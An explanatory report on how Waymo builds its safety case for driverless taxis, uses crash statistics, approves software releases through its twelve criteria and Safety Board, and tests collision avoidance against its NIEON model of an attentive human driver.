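# How Waymo uses crash data in its safety case and release decisions

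## What a safety case is and what Waymo has published

Waymo, an American subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs a taxi service without human drivers. It began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project and opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. According to Waymo's public crash statistics, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

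Whenever Waymo makes a major change to its software, adds a new vehicle or expands into a new area, it has to decide whether the result is safe enough for the road. It defends those decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Separately, it publishes a running comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. Those rates come from cars and software that have already been in service, so it isn't obvious what they can contribute to a decision about releasing a version that hasn't.

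### Driving without a driver

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together do the driving. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts these systems into levels, and Waymo's is at Level 4. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains that a Level 4 system performs the whole driving task within set conditions and never relies on a person to take over. If the main computer fails, or the weather becomes worse than the system can handle, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop.

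A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the developer built it for, such as roads, places, weather and times of day. An ODD can be as limited as residential streets with a 25 mph speed limit. Highway driving requires longer-range sensors, so a system that is ready for those streets may not be ready for an ODD that also includes highways.

Waymo counts a mile as rider-only when no human drives the car, either from inside or remotely. Remote staff can respond to the car's requests for information, such as whether a road is closed, but they cannot steer it. Waymo also logs many test miles with a trained operator on board. Those miles provide a different kind of evidence because the operator may take over and prevent a crash that would otherwise have been counted.

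### Risk and how much of it to accept

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. For example, when a Waymo car drives down a residential street where pedestrians may step out from behind a parked delivery van, the risk per mile rises with how often people step out, how likely the car is to then fail to stop in time, and how badly a pedestrian would be hurt at the speed of impact.

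Engineers can address each factor by placing the sensors so that fewer blind spots remain, or by making the car slow down beside anything that blocks its view. The risk that remains after such measures is called the residual risk. For example, a car driving slowly past a van may still hit a child who runs out at the last moment, and the only way to eliminate that risk is to keep the car off the road.

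Someone therefore has to state how much residual risk is tolerable. An acceptance criterion does this for one kind of risk, and a validation target sets the value the system has to reach. For the van, a hypothetical criterion is that the car injure pedestrians on such streets no more often than human drivers do. The target would then be an injury rate per million miles.

Together the criteria support the top claim of Waymo's safety case, the absence of unreasonable risk. The car industry defines safety the same way, and Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) that US regulation also requires vehicles on public roads to be free of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 counts a risk as unreasonable when it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts", so measurement alone cannot settle whether a risk is unreasonable.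 Data can show how often the car would hit a pedestrian, but how much of that danger pedestrians should bear for the sake of a taxi service is a moral question, and Favarò and colleagues accept that the answer needs public consensus. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), an academic paper on automated vehicles, uses the same definition of safety and calls for manufacturers to argue that their vehicles meet it both before release and after deployment.

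Absence of unreasonable risk is a different test from being safer than a human driver. A fleet could crash less often than human drivers and still pass parked vans too fast. Waymo therefore wants both aggregate criteria, which cover rates over many miles, and event-level criteria, which cover how the car behaves in a single situation.

### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases developed before self-driving cars, in industries that had to show formally that a complex system was safe and often did so only after a disaster. Favarò and colleagues cite the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people in 1988, and the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A safety case requires the operator to explain why the whole operation is safe, whereas a rulebook requires an inspector to check whether parts such as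 the brakes meet a specification. Critics can then challenge the operator's argument.

The main reference for self-driving vehicle safety cases is UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories developed with Edge Case Research. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular application and environment. Developers can choose their own methods under the standard.

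A safety case applies only to a particular application and environment, so an argument about taxi rides past parked vans does not cover freight on a freeway. Waymo's case, as Favarò and colleagues describe it, is limited to the rider-only taxi service and excludes test driving and the freight business that Waymo ran at the time. It covers the taxi service's dispatch, rider support, roadside help and remote assistance as well as the driving software.

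A company arguing for its own product may pick the favourable evidence, a criticism that Favarò and colleagues take from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Waymo's template for its arguments has one column for limitations and another for the alternatives that the writers rejected.

### The framework, the case and the crash statistics

Waymo's 2025 blog post *Safe to Deploy* distinguishes between the Safety Framework, the Safety Case and the Safety Impact data, whose similar names are easy to confuse. The Safety Framework is how the company works from day to day, including its principles, test methods and chain of approval. It covers the simulations and road tests that engineers run and the meeting at which managers approve the result.

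The Safety Case documents that framework and tests whether it works. It has to justify the criterion for pedestrians and explain why the simulator can be trusted. Safety Impact is Waymo's name for its public crash statistics, which show how the fleet has performed.

Waymo describes the role of its Safety Case in two slightly different ways. On the statistics page, Waymo calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and says it evaluates readiness through the methods in its Safety Case. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, instead place release approval in the Safety Framework and use the Safety Case to check the framework. Since the two share the same readiness criteria, the difference may be small in practice. The 2025 description is more useful, though, because it recognizes that a release can pass every test in the framework when the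 tests are too weak, a problem that the safety case should reveal.

### What Waymo has published so far

Waymo has published its methods and results separately from the start. Its October 2020 post, *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*, introduced one paper on each. In the methods paper, Webb and colleagues describe how Waymo tests its hardware, driving behaviour and fleet operations, using simulation, closed courses and public roads. They treat readiness as a decision the company makes repeatedly. Unlike a manufacturer that sells its cars, Waymo keeps control of them after launch, so it can start with a small fleet, monitor it, and restrict it if something goes wrong. The results paper reported Waymo's driving record over 6.1 million miles with a trained operator on board and 65,000 miles without one.

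*Building a Credible Case for Safety* followed in March 2023. The accompanying announcement, Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), offered the approach to any developer of driverless vehicles. Despite its title, the paper explains how Waymo structures and reviews its safety case but does not publish the case itself. Favarò and colleagues call it "a methods paper, not a results paper". The template for arguments has an evidence column, but its entries link to internal documents. The one worked example, on collision avoidance tests, is an outline. Favarò and colleagues also concede that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system, and that a poor argument does not imply a bad one.

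*Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023), a short conference paper published that June, discusses what crash counts can contribute to a judgement of readiness and warns of a "credibility paradox". Waymo records even the lightest contact, while human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so the human data are the weaker side of that comparison. For severe crashes, the human records are fairly complete, but Waymo has had too few such crashes for firm statistics.

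Of Waymo's publications, the 2025 approval guidelines describe the release decision most directly. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria for approving a release and describe who signs it off. They omit the numerical targets because, they say, industry and regulators have not yet agreed which measures to use, and they refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of the targets. The guidelines therefore show that Waymo compares a predicted crash rate with a human benchmark, but not what margin it requires.

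As of early December 2026, Waymo's safety case still appears to be unpublished. Waymo's *Safety* page includes a "Safety Case Framework", and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026), a paper that SAE International scheduled for April, describes a single test method. Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety case programme (Waymo, 2025), so some outsiders have examined the programme. Others can study the methods and count the crashes, but they cannot follow the argument that connects them for any particular release.

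### Safety before, at and after release

In their 2023 safety case paper, Favarò and colleagues also divide the life of a release into three stages. This scheme best explains where crash data belong.

During development, safety is "an emergent development property". The team first decides on the vehicle, the kind of operation, the ODD and the size of the deployment, then designs and tests for that context. For example, if the ODD includes streets with parked vans, engineers write a requirement at this stage for the car to slow down beside them, and check that it does. Favarò and colleagues include this work in the safety case partly because critics see safety cases as something companies write once the product is finished.

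At release, safety means "an acceptable prediction and/or observation". Reviewers compare the results for one configuration of the system, in one planned deployment, with the targets. They use tests of the new version, field data from earlier versions, simulations and expert judgement. In the van example, they want to know how often the new software, with no operator to intervene, would hit someone who steps out. Missing a target delays approval. The reviewers also ask whether staff can monitor the fleet and respond quickly, since no forecast will cover every rare event.

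Waymo calls the stage after the cars enter service "continuous confidence growth". Monitoring shows whether the fleet performs as the reviewers predicted, and the statistics become more reliable as the miles accumulate. If a certain severe crash happens once in ten million miles on average, a fleet that has driven one million miles, as Waymo's had in early 2023, has about a 90% chance of having had none, so the absence of such crashes is weak evidence of safety. A fleet with 271 million miles should have had about 27, enough for a usable estimate of the rate. Favarò and colleagues expected in 2023 that it would take years to gain high confidence in such counts of actual harm.

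In Waymo's approval guidelines, Favarò and colleagues assign the company's published crash comparisons to this last stage, continuous confidence growth. These papers look back on the fleet's performance, and include a comparison with human crash rates at 7.1 million miles and a study of insurance claims at 25.3 million. Favarò and colleagues complain that people often confuse prospective and retrospective evidence. Prospective evidence is the set of estimates Waymo makes before deployment, from simulation, closed courses and road tests. Retrospective evidence is measured during the deployment itself, and later confirms the estimates for a specific ODD.

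Waymo's early data releases illustrate the difference. The record from 2020 contained 47 contacts, 29 of which came from counterfactual simulations, in which analysts worked out what would have happened if the test operator had not taken over. The record of the first million rider-only miles contained 20 contacts, all of them real.

The safety of a new release is by definition a prediction, as Favaro and colleagues put it, and retrospective evidence contributes to that prediction through the rider-only record of earlier software. The share of such data grows as the service grows. How useful the record is depends on how much has changed, and the 2025 guidelines allow data from earlier configurations only if these "remain behaviorally relevant". If the new version takes a different path past a van, for example, its predecessor's clean record is weaker evidence, but the guidelines contain no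 rule for how much to discount it.

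## How Waymo argues for and approves a release

"Absence of unreasonable risk" is too broad a claim for an engineer to test, so Waymo breaks it down into particular hazards and decides what result is acceptable for each kind of hazard. Its managers then judge every new release against those criteria.

### Hazards in three layers

In their 2023 safety case paper, Favarò and colleagues sort hazards (potential sources of harm) into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its equipment, such as a blind spot between two sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the car in a busy public service, where someone with bad intentions might get into it.

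The layers overlap, and a change in one layer may remedy a hazard in another. For example, slowing down near an obstruction is a behavioural remedy for an architectural blind spot.

A hazard causes harm only through a chain of events. Something triggers it, such as a broken sensor or a road layout the engineers never considered. The car then does something dangerous while somebody is in the way, and nobody prevents the collision in time. If the car swings wide around a parked van on an empty street, the chain breaks because there is no one to hit.

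Waymo can measure its performance at any point in this chain. Favarò and colleagues call crash counts lagging indicators because crashes come at the end, and contrast them with leading indicators, which flag hazardous behaviour earlier. Close passes are far more common than crashes, so a reviewer can learn more from them about a release that has driven few miles. But they are less direct evidence, because nobody knows exactly how many close passes correspond to one injury.

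All of this works only for hazards that someone has identified. The argument assumes that Waymo can draw up a "sufficiently exhaustive" list, and no test can prove that the list is complete. Favarò and colleagues call the work of finding missing hazards "discovery".

### Mapping the evidence about driving

Even with a good list of hazards, Waymo could test some kinds of driving heavily and neglect others. Favarò and colleagues therefore map every criterion for behavioural hazards along five dimensions. The parked van from the previous section can illustrate each dimension.

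| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Example with a parked van |
|---|---|---|
| Severity potential | Minor to severe harm | How badly would an impact at this speed hurt a pedestrian? |
| Conflict role | Initiator or responder | Did the car swerve at the pedestrian, or did the pedestrian step out? |
| Behavioural capability | Obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts, avoiding collisions | Does the car keep to the limit, slow down before the van, and brake when someone appears? |
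| Functionality status | Normal or degraded | Can the car still do this with a failed sensor? |
| Level of aggregation | Single events or overall rates | Was this pass acceptable, and how often do such passes end in injury? |

The initiator of a conflict is the road user who first does something surprising that another has to respond to, and the responder is that other road user. These roles are separate from legal fault. Waymo can grade the severity of crash injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal).

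The map shows gaps in what each method covers. For example, Waymo's collision avoidance tests examine how the car responds to conflicts that others start, with all its equipment working. They provide no evidence about conflicts that the car itself starts and only weaker evidence about the most severe crashes, so other methods have to cover those areas. Waymo also cannot simply use a human crash rate as the standard for degraded operation, because a computer with a failed component often has no human counterpart.

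A covered region of the map may still contain tests that are too easy. Waymo has to address that possibility separately, in its claims for each criterion.

### The claim template

Every criterion in the safety case comes with a claim of the same form. The claim states that the criterion is an explicit way of judging how the car will perform without a driver, for a given context and a given part of the map. Favarò and colleagues split the support for this claim into two subclaims:

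1. The criterion is reasonable.
2. The method provides credible evidence that the car meets it.

Suppose the criterion is that the car must injure pedestrians beside parked vans no more often than human drivers do. To support the first subclaim, the writers would have to defend using human drivers as the standard, including whether the average should count drunk and distracted drivers. To support the second, they would have to show that the simulator and road tests give a trustworthy estimate of the injury rate. Even excellent evidence for the second subclaim is no help if the first fails, because a car could easily satisfy a lax criterion.

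The writers set out the argument in a table with columns for the context, the argument, the evidence, the limitations and the counter-arguments. The last two columns respond to Nancy Leveson's criticism of safety cases. Many developers draw their cases as tree diagrams in which each claim branches into supporting claims. Leveson argues that this structure encourages confirmation bias, because people fill the branches with whatever supports the conclusion. Favarò and colleagues concede that the criticism may also apply to Waymo's tables. They added the limitations column so that a tidy, consistent format would not "oversell" the car's performance. The counter-arguments column borrows from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's method of analysing arguments, which includes rebuttals. There, writers must name an alternative approach and explain why they rejected it.

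Including a column for objections does not guarantee strong ones, and their strength depends largely on who writes them. At Waymo, a team of certified safety experts who did not develop the test methods writes the safety case. The people responsible for the methods then check that the description is accurate, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This makes it harder for engineers to evaluate their own work, although everyone involved works for Waymo.

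Favarò and colleagues describe a "case credibility assessment" that checks the safety case as a whole. Working from the top down, assessors ask whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together are enough to support the conclusion. Working from the bottom up, they assess the confidence and coverage that the evidence provides. Confidence depends on the quality of the engineering and on whether staff follow the process consistently. Coverage depends on whether the tests represent the conditions the car will meet, so a simulator that reproduces braking accurately but has hardly any wet roads would provide poor coverage. The assessment also includes implementation, using audits and monitoring to check whether the company does what the case describes.

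### Single events and overall rates

Event-level and aggregate criteria can each miss something the other shows. Favarò and colleagues illustrate this with a two-by-two matrix of event-level and aggregate results. The decision is fairly easy when both results are good or both are bad, and difficult when only one is good.

Favaro and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on aggregate figures, because these can hide a serious problem that arises only in rare situations. For example, the car might tend to pull out in front of motorcycles at one type of junction. If that type accounts for one mile in 10,000, and the crash rate there is 100 times the fleet's average elsewhere, it raises the overall rate by only about 1%. Reviewers would not notice this in the total, although a single recording of the manoeuvre might alarm them.

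The reverse can also happen. The other driver may seem to be at fault in each of a hundred minor rear-end collisions, yet the way the car brakes may make such collisions more common than they are for human drivers, which would only show up in the collision rate.

Analysts cannot always trace a rate back to the events behind it, because Waymo's estimates may involve extrapolation, and an extrapolated crash has no recording to examine. Reviewing events is therefore a separate task from calculating rates.

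Event-level and aggregate evidence are harder to separate in practice. *Carefully managing risk as we scale*, a slide presentation by Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, lists the comparison with a model human driver as event-level evidence. The 2023 safety case paper classes the acceptance criterion for the same tests as aggregate. Both descriptions make sense because engineers can study a single simulated conflict, but Waymo sets the pass mark for a whole group of them.

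In the 2025 approval guidelines, Favarò and colleagues call the choice between aggregate and event-level measures a "false choice" and reject the idea that it reflects a dispute between utilitarian and rule-based ethics. Using both is clearly better than using one, but it does not settle what to do when a release has an excellent predicted crash rate and one disturbing type of event. The guidelines leave that decision to the people who approve the release.

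### The twelve criteria

The 2025 guidelines by Favarò and colleagues set out twelve criteria, which also form the branches of the safety case. Some concern how well the car drives, and others whether teams have done their work properly.

For **system safety**, analysts look for the causes of each hazard, including malfunctions, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. They estimate how likely each cause is and how severe its worst plausible result would be. Engineers must address any risk above a set target. Waymo also tracks how much of the planned analysis its teams have finished.

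For **cybersecurity**, staff similarly judge how difficult an attack would be and how much damage it could do, then deal with or escalate any vulnerability that poses a substantial risk.

**Verification and validation** checks whether the car and the service meet their written requirements. Each requirement has measurable criteria, and Waymo assesses the risk of every requirement that has not met them.

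Several criteria deal with crashes and serious injuries. In **collision avoidance testing**, Waymo runs the new software through conflicts that other road users start and compares it with a reference driver, such as a model of an attentive human. The comparison covers whether each would crash and how bad the injuries would be. The minimum score varies between groups of scenarios.

For **predicted collision risk**, Waymo estimates the release's collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human benchmark adjusted to similar driving. The estimate combines real collisions, simulated collisions and near-collisions from testing and past operations. Reviewers consider how confident they are in the difference from the benchmark. They also check whether the car handles particular interactions badly and whether it has got worse since earlier releases.

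The **high severity assessment** covers foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury. Waymo checks how many of them its tests include and how the car performs in them. It also tracks how quickly staff discover new ones, since frequent discoveries suggest that the list is far from complete.

The criterion for **vulnerable road users** collects notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists from all the other criteria. Reviewers judge these events qualitatively against targets that depend on the context. This can reveal a weakness, such as in handling cyclists, that appears under several criteria but is too slight to cause a failure on any one of them.

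A car can avoid crashes and still break traffic laws or hold up other vehicles. For **rules of the road**, Waymo translates traffic law into testable requirements and sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios. For the most important rules, it also compares the car's predicted rate of compliance with a target, and reviewers examine a sample of events. **Impeded progress** covers cars that stop improperly, drive too slowly or become stranded. Waymo sets target rates for such events near high-speed routes, for the delay to other vehicles and for trips the car cannot finish. It also estimates how much impeded progress contributes to collisions.

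The remaining criteria deal with known problems. Under **conservative severity estimates**, staff judge a software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, even if the incident that revealed it was harmless. The review is complete when every bug within its scope has an "appropriate disposition". **Risk management** covers gaps between what the car should do and what Waymo expects it to do. If a risk remains above "very low" after mitigation, Waymo escalates it and sets a deadline for resolving it. Under **Field Safety**, Waymo monitors the deployed fleet for new risks and periodically reviews the monitoring programme itself.

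As worded, these criteria allow a release to go ahead with known problems. The disposition of a bug doesn't have to be a repair, and senior staff can review and approve an escalated issue. Some allowance like this is necessary because no developer could wait for software without bugs, but only Waymo knows which problems it has accepted.

### How earlier deployments feed into the criteria

The definitions that Favarò and colleagues give for the individual criteria show where data from earlier deployments enter the review.

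| Use of data from earlier deployments | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Included in the definition | Verification and validation; predicted collision risk; rules of the road; Field Safety |
| Included through other criteria | Vulnerable road users |
| Possible under the wording | Cybersecurity; conservative severity estimates; risk management |
| Not mentioned in the definition | System safety; collision avoidance testing; impeded progress; high severity assessment |

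Some cases are uncertain because terms such as "on-road driving" could refer to the taxi service or to test drives with an operator on board.

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers is not one of the twelve criteria. Like predicted collision risk, it compares a crash rate with a human benchmark, but predicted collision risk is an estimate for one release before it enters service, and it includes simulated collisions. Waymo calculates the published rates from driverless miles its fleet has already completed and compares them with human benchmarks for surface streets. The published rates therefore combine many versions of the software and provide no direct evidence about freeways.

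The published comparison comes after the decision to release. It can show that the approval process has produced good results in the past, which is a reason to trust it, but a release doesn't have to pass this comparison to be approved.

A collision in the taxi service can still affect the next release decision. It may count towards the predicted collision rate of later software if the version involved behaves similarly enough to the new one. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes how engineers replay old driving logs with new software in control, so a crash can supply a test situation even when it no longer counts towards the predicted rate.

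### From the methodology owners to the Safety Board

The 2025 guidelines describe three tiers of people who help approve a release. To see what each tier does, suppose Waymo wants to release software that can drive in denser fog than before.

Waymo starts by setting targets well before the software is ready, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. Each test method has an owner, a specialist responsible for how Waymo carries it out. The owners recommend targets for the fog release. Senior technical and management staff on the Safety Framework Steering Committee turn these recommendations into formal guidance, which the Safety Board approves with or without changes.

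When the candidate software is ready, each owner writes a report on how it performed and presents the findings in person. The owner of the collision tests might report that the car does well in daylight fog but brakes late for cyclists at night. Victor says a "highly cross functional group" then conducts a review that leads to a recommendation for the Safety Board. The Steering Committee drafts that recommendation after considering all the reports together. The Safety Board makes the decision and is accountable for it. In 2020 the Board consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

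Reviewers consider more than the twelve criteria. Parallel reviews examine whether the taxi service is ready to support the new capability and handle incidents. Waymo might add a special review if it were also introducing a new vehicle or set of sensors. Reviewers also receive what Favarò and colleagues call a "hillclimbing report", a set of measures showing whether each software change improved performance as intended. New measures usually begin as background information and become formal criteria only after they prove useful.

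No criterion formally outranks another. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that some may carry more weight in practice, for example because a method is more mature or its data are better, but they publish no weights. The Board reads the results side by side and reaches a judgement, which they call a "qualitative aggregation of residual risk", rather than adding up scores.

A good average does not always outweigh a single event. According to a footnote in the guidelines, individual events have blocked an entire deployment and led Waymo to restrict one already under way. Favarò and colleagues do not describe the events.

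### Mileage caps, locations and phased rollout

The Safety Board also decides how a release enters service. If it has doubts about the night-time results, it can approve the fog software for daytime only, or leave the densest fog out of the operational design domain. Results from individual test methods can affect these limits. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* says that trends across methods may lead Waymo to change the scope or scale of driverless operations.

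The Board also caps the number of miles the fleet may drive. If reviewers predict 0.05 serious crashes per million miles, they would expect 0.1 such crashes over two million miles and one over twenty million. The cap limits the total harm that could occur, which is particularly valuable when the prediction may be wrong, but it doesn't reduce the risk on any particular mile.

The Board also decides how to divide those miles between cities. The same software may face light rain in one city and heavy rain in another, even though both fall within its approved conditions. Favarò and colleagues explain that the Board can allow fewer miles where it is less certain of the car's performance.

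Finally, Waymo introduces the release in stages and monitors the first cars most closely. This limits the damage a defect can do, but an early stage covers too few miles for crashes to reveal a rare defect. Waymo would have to notice it from more frequent signs, such as late braking.

These internal limits can be much tighter than the legal ones. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, reproduces the driving conditions that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025. They included freeways, all speed limits, all times of day, and all rain and fog, and excluded only widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo reserved the right to restrict some or all of its cars further by area, time or weather, and said it would complete its own validation before starting driverless service in any new area. The permit therefore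 left Waymo most decisions about where and when a given release could drive.

### Watching the fleet after launch

The prediction behind an approval can be wrong, so Waymo relies on its Field Safety programme to catch problems that the review missed. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes the programme as it stood in 2020. Any employee can submit a concern, and reports also come from riders, suppliers and members of the public. Engineers are on call around the clock and can stop all or part of the fleet from operating.

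A committee from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams reviews incoming reports and decides how to respond. If the manufacturer of the base vehicle announced a recall, for instance, the committee would consider whether to restrict the cars until a permanent repair was available.

Field Safety can pick up a problem without a collision, whereas the published crash statistics need enough collisions to calculate a rate. In September 2025, for example, Waymo's field monitoring identified a car that slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. That event begins the chronology in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

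Staff report what they learn to the methodology owners and the developers of later software, who can write a missing requirement, add a test scenario or revise a target. Field Safety is therefore both a criterion for approving a release and the way Waymo finds out whether the approval was sound. Finding out quickly is very important because every car running the same software may share the same defect.

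### Expert judgement and outside scrutiny

Leaving the final decision to people makes sense partly because the criteria have no common unit. For example, it is hard to say how many stranded cars would be as bad as one security vulnerability. Favarò and colleagues say that a fully quantitative total of risks from such different sources is "not currently achievable". Experts would still have to choose the weights in any formula. A formula could also let a strong score for routine driving cancel out a serious failure, whereas a committee can stop a release because of one event.

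Waymo takes sensible precautions against wishful thinking in that judgement. The Board approves targets in advance, the specialists who run the tests do not make the final decision, and a separate team examines the reasoning in the safety case.

However, it is impossible to tell from outside the company how well they work. Waymo has not published the targets, the results for any release or the number of releases that the Board has rejected. The published version of the high severity criterion gives the threshold for prioritizing a scenario only as ">X%". An outsider cannot distinguish a demanding target from one that almost any release would meet. The missing information matters more because the executives who approve a release also have a commercial interest in expanding the service.

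Favarò and colleagues say they omit the targets because there are no agreed measures. That is a reason not to propose a standard for everyone, but it would not prevent Waymo from disclosing its own targets. The 2020 methods paper gives a more practical reason for collision tests, describing their scenarios and metrics as proprietary. Publishing every scenario might help competitors, but Waymo could still publish a target before a review and the result afterwards, along with the Board's reasons if it approved a release that had missed a target. This would let others see how the Board used its discretion without taking that discretion away.

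Such information became more important in November 2026, when California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo had paused its freeway service in May and taken corrective action before gradually resuming service from late July, but that its cars continued to enter active construction zones. Waymo had judged the service ready to return, but the DMV concluded that it was an "imminent hazard". Without the targets and predictions, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's reviewers failed to foresee these incidents or foresaw them and considered the risk acceptable.

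## Collision avoidance tests against a model human driver

One of Waymo's twelve criteria is collision avoidance testing, which compares new software with a model human driver in simulated emergencies. Waymo's paper on this testing, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, was first released in December 2022 and reports results for the software Waymo used to begin driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

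Waymo needs collision avoidance tests because the worst crashes are too rare to learn from on the road. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that a fleet would have to drive more than 10 billion miles to show a statistically significant effect on fatal crashes. That is about 37 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. In a simulator, Waymo can test each new release in the same emergencies within weeks.

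### Initiators and responders

In every test, the initiator is another road user, such as a driver who runs a red light, and the Waymo car is the responder. Good driving differs between the two roles. The initiator could have prevented the conflict by stopping at the light, while the responder has to notice the danger and react in time.

A responder can also prevent a conflict by driving carefully, for example by slowing down beside a parked van. Scanlon and colleagues call this conflict avoidance, and use "collision avoidance" only for urgent braking or swerving after a conflict has begun. Waymo's test programme scores only collision avoidance.

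Treating the two roles separately makes sense. People will go on running red lights, so records of human crashes are a good guide to the conflicts that others will start, but not to those a computer might start, because software can fail in ways that people don't. A model of human reactions also can't serve as a standard for the initiator, since a good driver would not have run the light.

Testing conflicts that the car starts also requires predicting how the other person would react. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nuro, another developer of automated vehicles, makes that prediction. When its simulated car starts a conflict, Nuro gives a model human a range of possible response times. If those response times lead to a 20% chance of an injury crash and a 30% chance of a damage-only crash, the conflict counts as 0.2 injury crashes and 0.3 damage-only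 crashes. Nuro re-simulated 250,000 miles of test driving this way, and the conflicts its car started added up to 0.4 injury crashes and 1.7 damage-only crashes.

Those totals depend heavily on Nuro's assumption about how quickly other people react. Still, they show that a developer can quantify the danger from conflicts its own car creates. Waymo assesses such conflicts with its other methods, including hazard analysis and simulations of ordinary driving.

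### Where the scenarios come from

Waymo's engineers start with a standard vocabulary for describing conflicts. It covers the type of road user, where each one starts and ends up, the manoeuvre, the road layout and any signals or signs. The engineers combine these elements systematically, then discard combinations that cannot produce a conflict or that fall outside the operational design domain. They also add factors that make a scene harder, such as a steep hill, low sun or a parked truck that blocks the view.

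Waymo next compares the list with human crashes. National crash databases show which types of crash happen, but contain little information about how the vehicles moved beforehand. Waymo gets realistic speeds and accelerations for the other road users from dashcam footage, studies that record ordinary people's driving, and its own cars' recordings of surrounding traffic.

For San Francisco, the engineers started with the scenarios they had used in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and dropped irrelevant ones, such as those with roundabouts. They searched driving logs for differences between the two places. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone suddenly breaks away from a crowd. Double-parked delivery trucks were also more common there, and in one new scenario a person jumps from the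 back of a truck into the car's path.

The resulting set contained more than 13,000 scenarios. Of these, 48% involved pedestrians or cyclists, and the rest involved other vehicles. Waymo divided the scenarios into 35 safety groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. One group, for example, covers vehicles that cut across the car's path at a right angle.

In a group full of easy or impossible scenarios, a good driver and a mediocre one would get the same score. Waymo therefore varies the response time of its model driver and runs a statistical test to see whether the model's failure rate changes. If it doesn't, engineers add more scenarios to that group. This check doesn't use the Waymo car's results, which is a sensible protection against choosing scenarios that favor the car.

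Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road. A scenario a driver might meet once in a lifetime can count as much as one that happens every week, so the test score does not translate into a crash rate.

### Simulation and the closed track

Waymo scores every scenario in simulation, but much of the sensor data comes from a closed track. Test drivers act out a conflict at a safe distance while a car records it. Engineers can then change the other vehicle's position or speed to create an emergency that would be too dangerous to stage. Where this is impractical, as with high-speed crashes or light rail vehicles, they generate the sensor data by computer.

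The software under test then drives through the scene. The simulator delays each part of the system by its 95th-percentile running time on the road. This is cautious because the parts are unlikely to all be that slow at once.

Before each new driverless launch, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the candidate software in control. Soft mannequins replace pedestrians and cyclists. A specialist sits behind the wheel, but the car keeps driving itself even if it is going to hit a mannequin. Waymo then checks that the simulator produced at least as many collisions as the track did. This comparison only works with targets a car can hit harmlessly, so it is a much weaker check on simulated crashes between vehicles.

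### The NIEON model

Waymo calls its model driver NIEON, which stands for non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes an always attentive driver who "simply does not exist in the human population". The working definition is less demanding: the driver must be looking through the windscreen at the path ahead and must not be sleepy or intoxicated. A person could meet both conditions while thinking about something else.

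Traditional models give drivers a fixed response time, such as 1.25 seconds when the car ahead brakes. But people respond faster when danger appears suddenly, and in real traffic it is often unclear when to start measuring the response time. A car approaching on a side road may be visible for several seconds before anyone could tell that it won't stop.

Waymo's researchers time a driver's response from the first surprising evidence, meaning the first thing that contradicts what the driver expects. If the car ahead brakes on an empty freeway, its brake lights are surprising, so timing starts when they come on. If the car ahead brakes for a red light that both drivers can see, its brake lights are expected, so they don't start the timing.

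The researchers also mark the moment when the evidence of a conflict has become clear. For a car closing in on another, this is when the car ahead is expanding in the driver's view at 0.05 radians per second, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The ramp-up time is the interval between the two moments.

To find how ramp-up time affects response time, they examined 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. They left out drivers who were impaired or had looked away. The best-fitting line was:

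response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

A driver therefore responds in 0.63 seconds to an instantly obvious danger and in 1.57 seconds to one that takes two seconds to become clear.

The researchers then compared the formula with average response times from four driving-simulator experiments. In three of them, people took longer to respond than the formula predicted, in one case 3.16 seconds instead of 2.36. Four averages are only a weak test of the formula, but predicting responses that are too fast makes NIEON harder to beat. Waymo has since fitted similar models to many other kinds of conflict.

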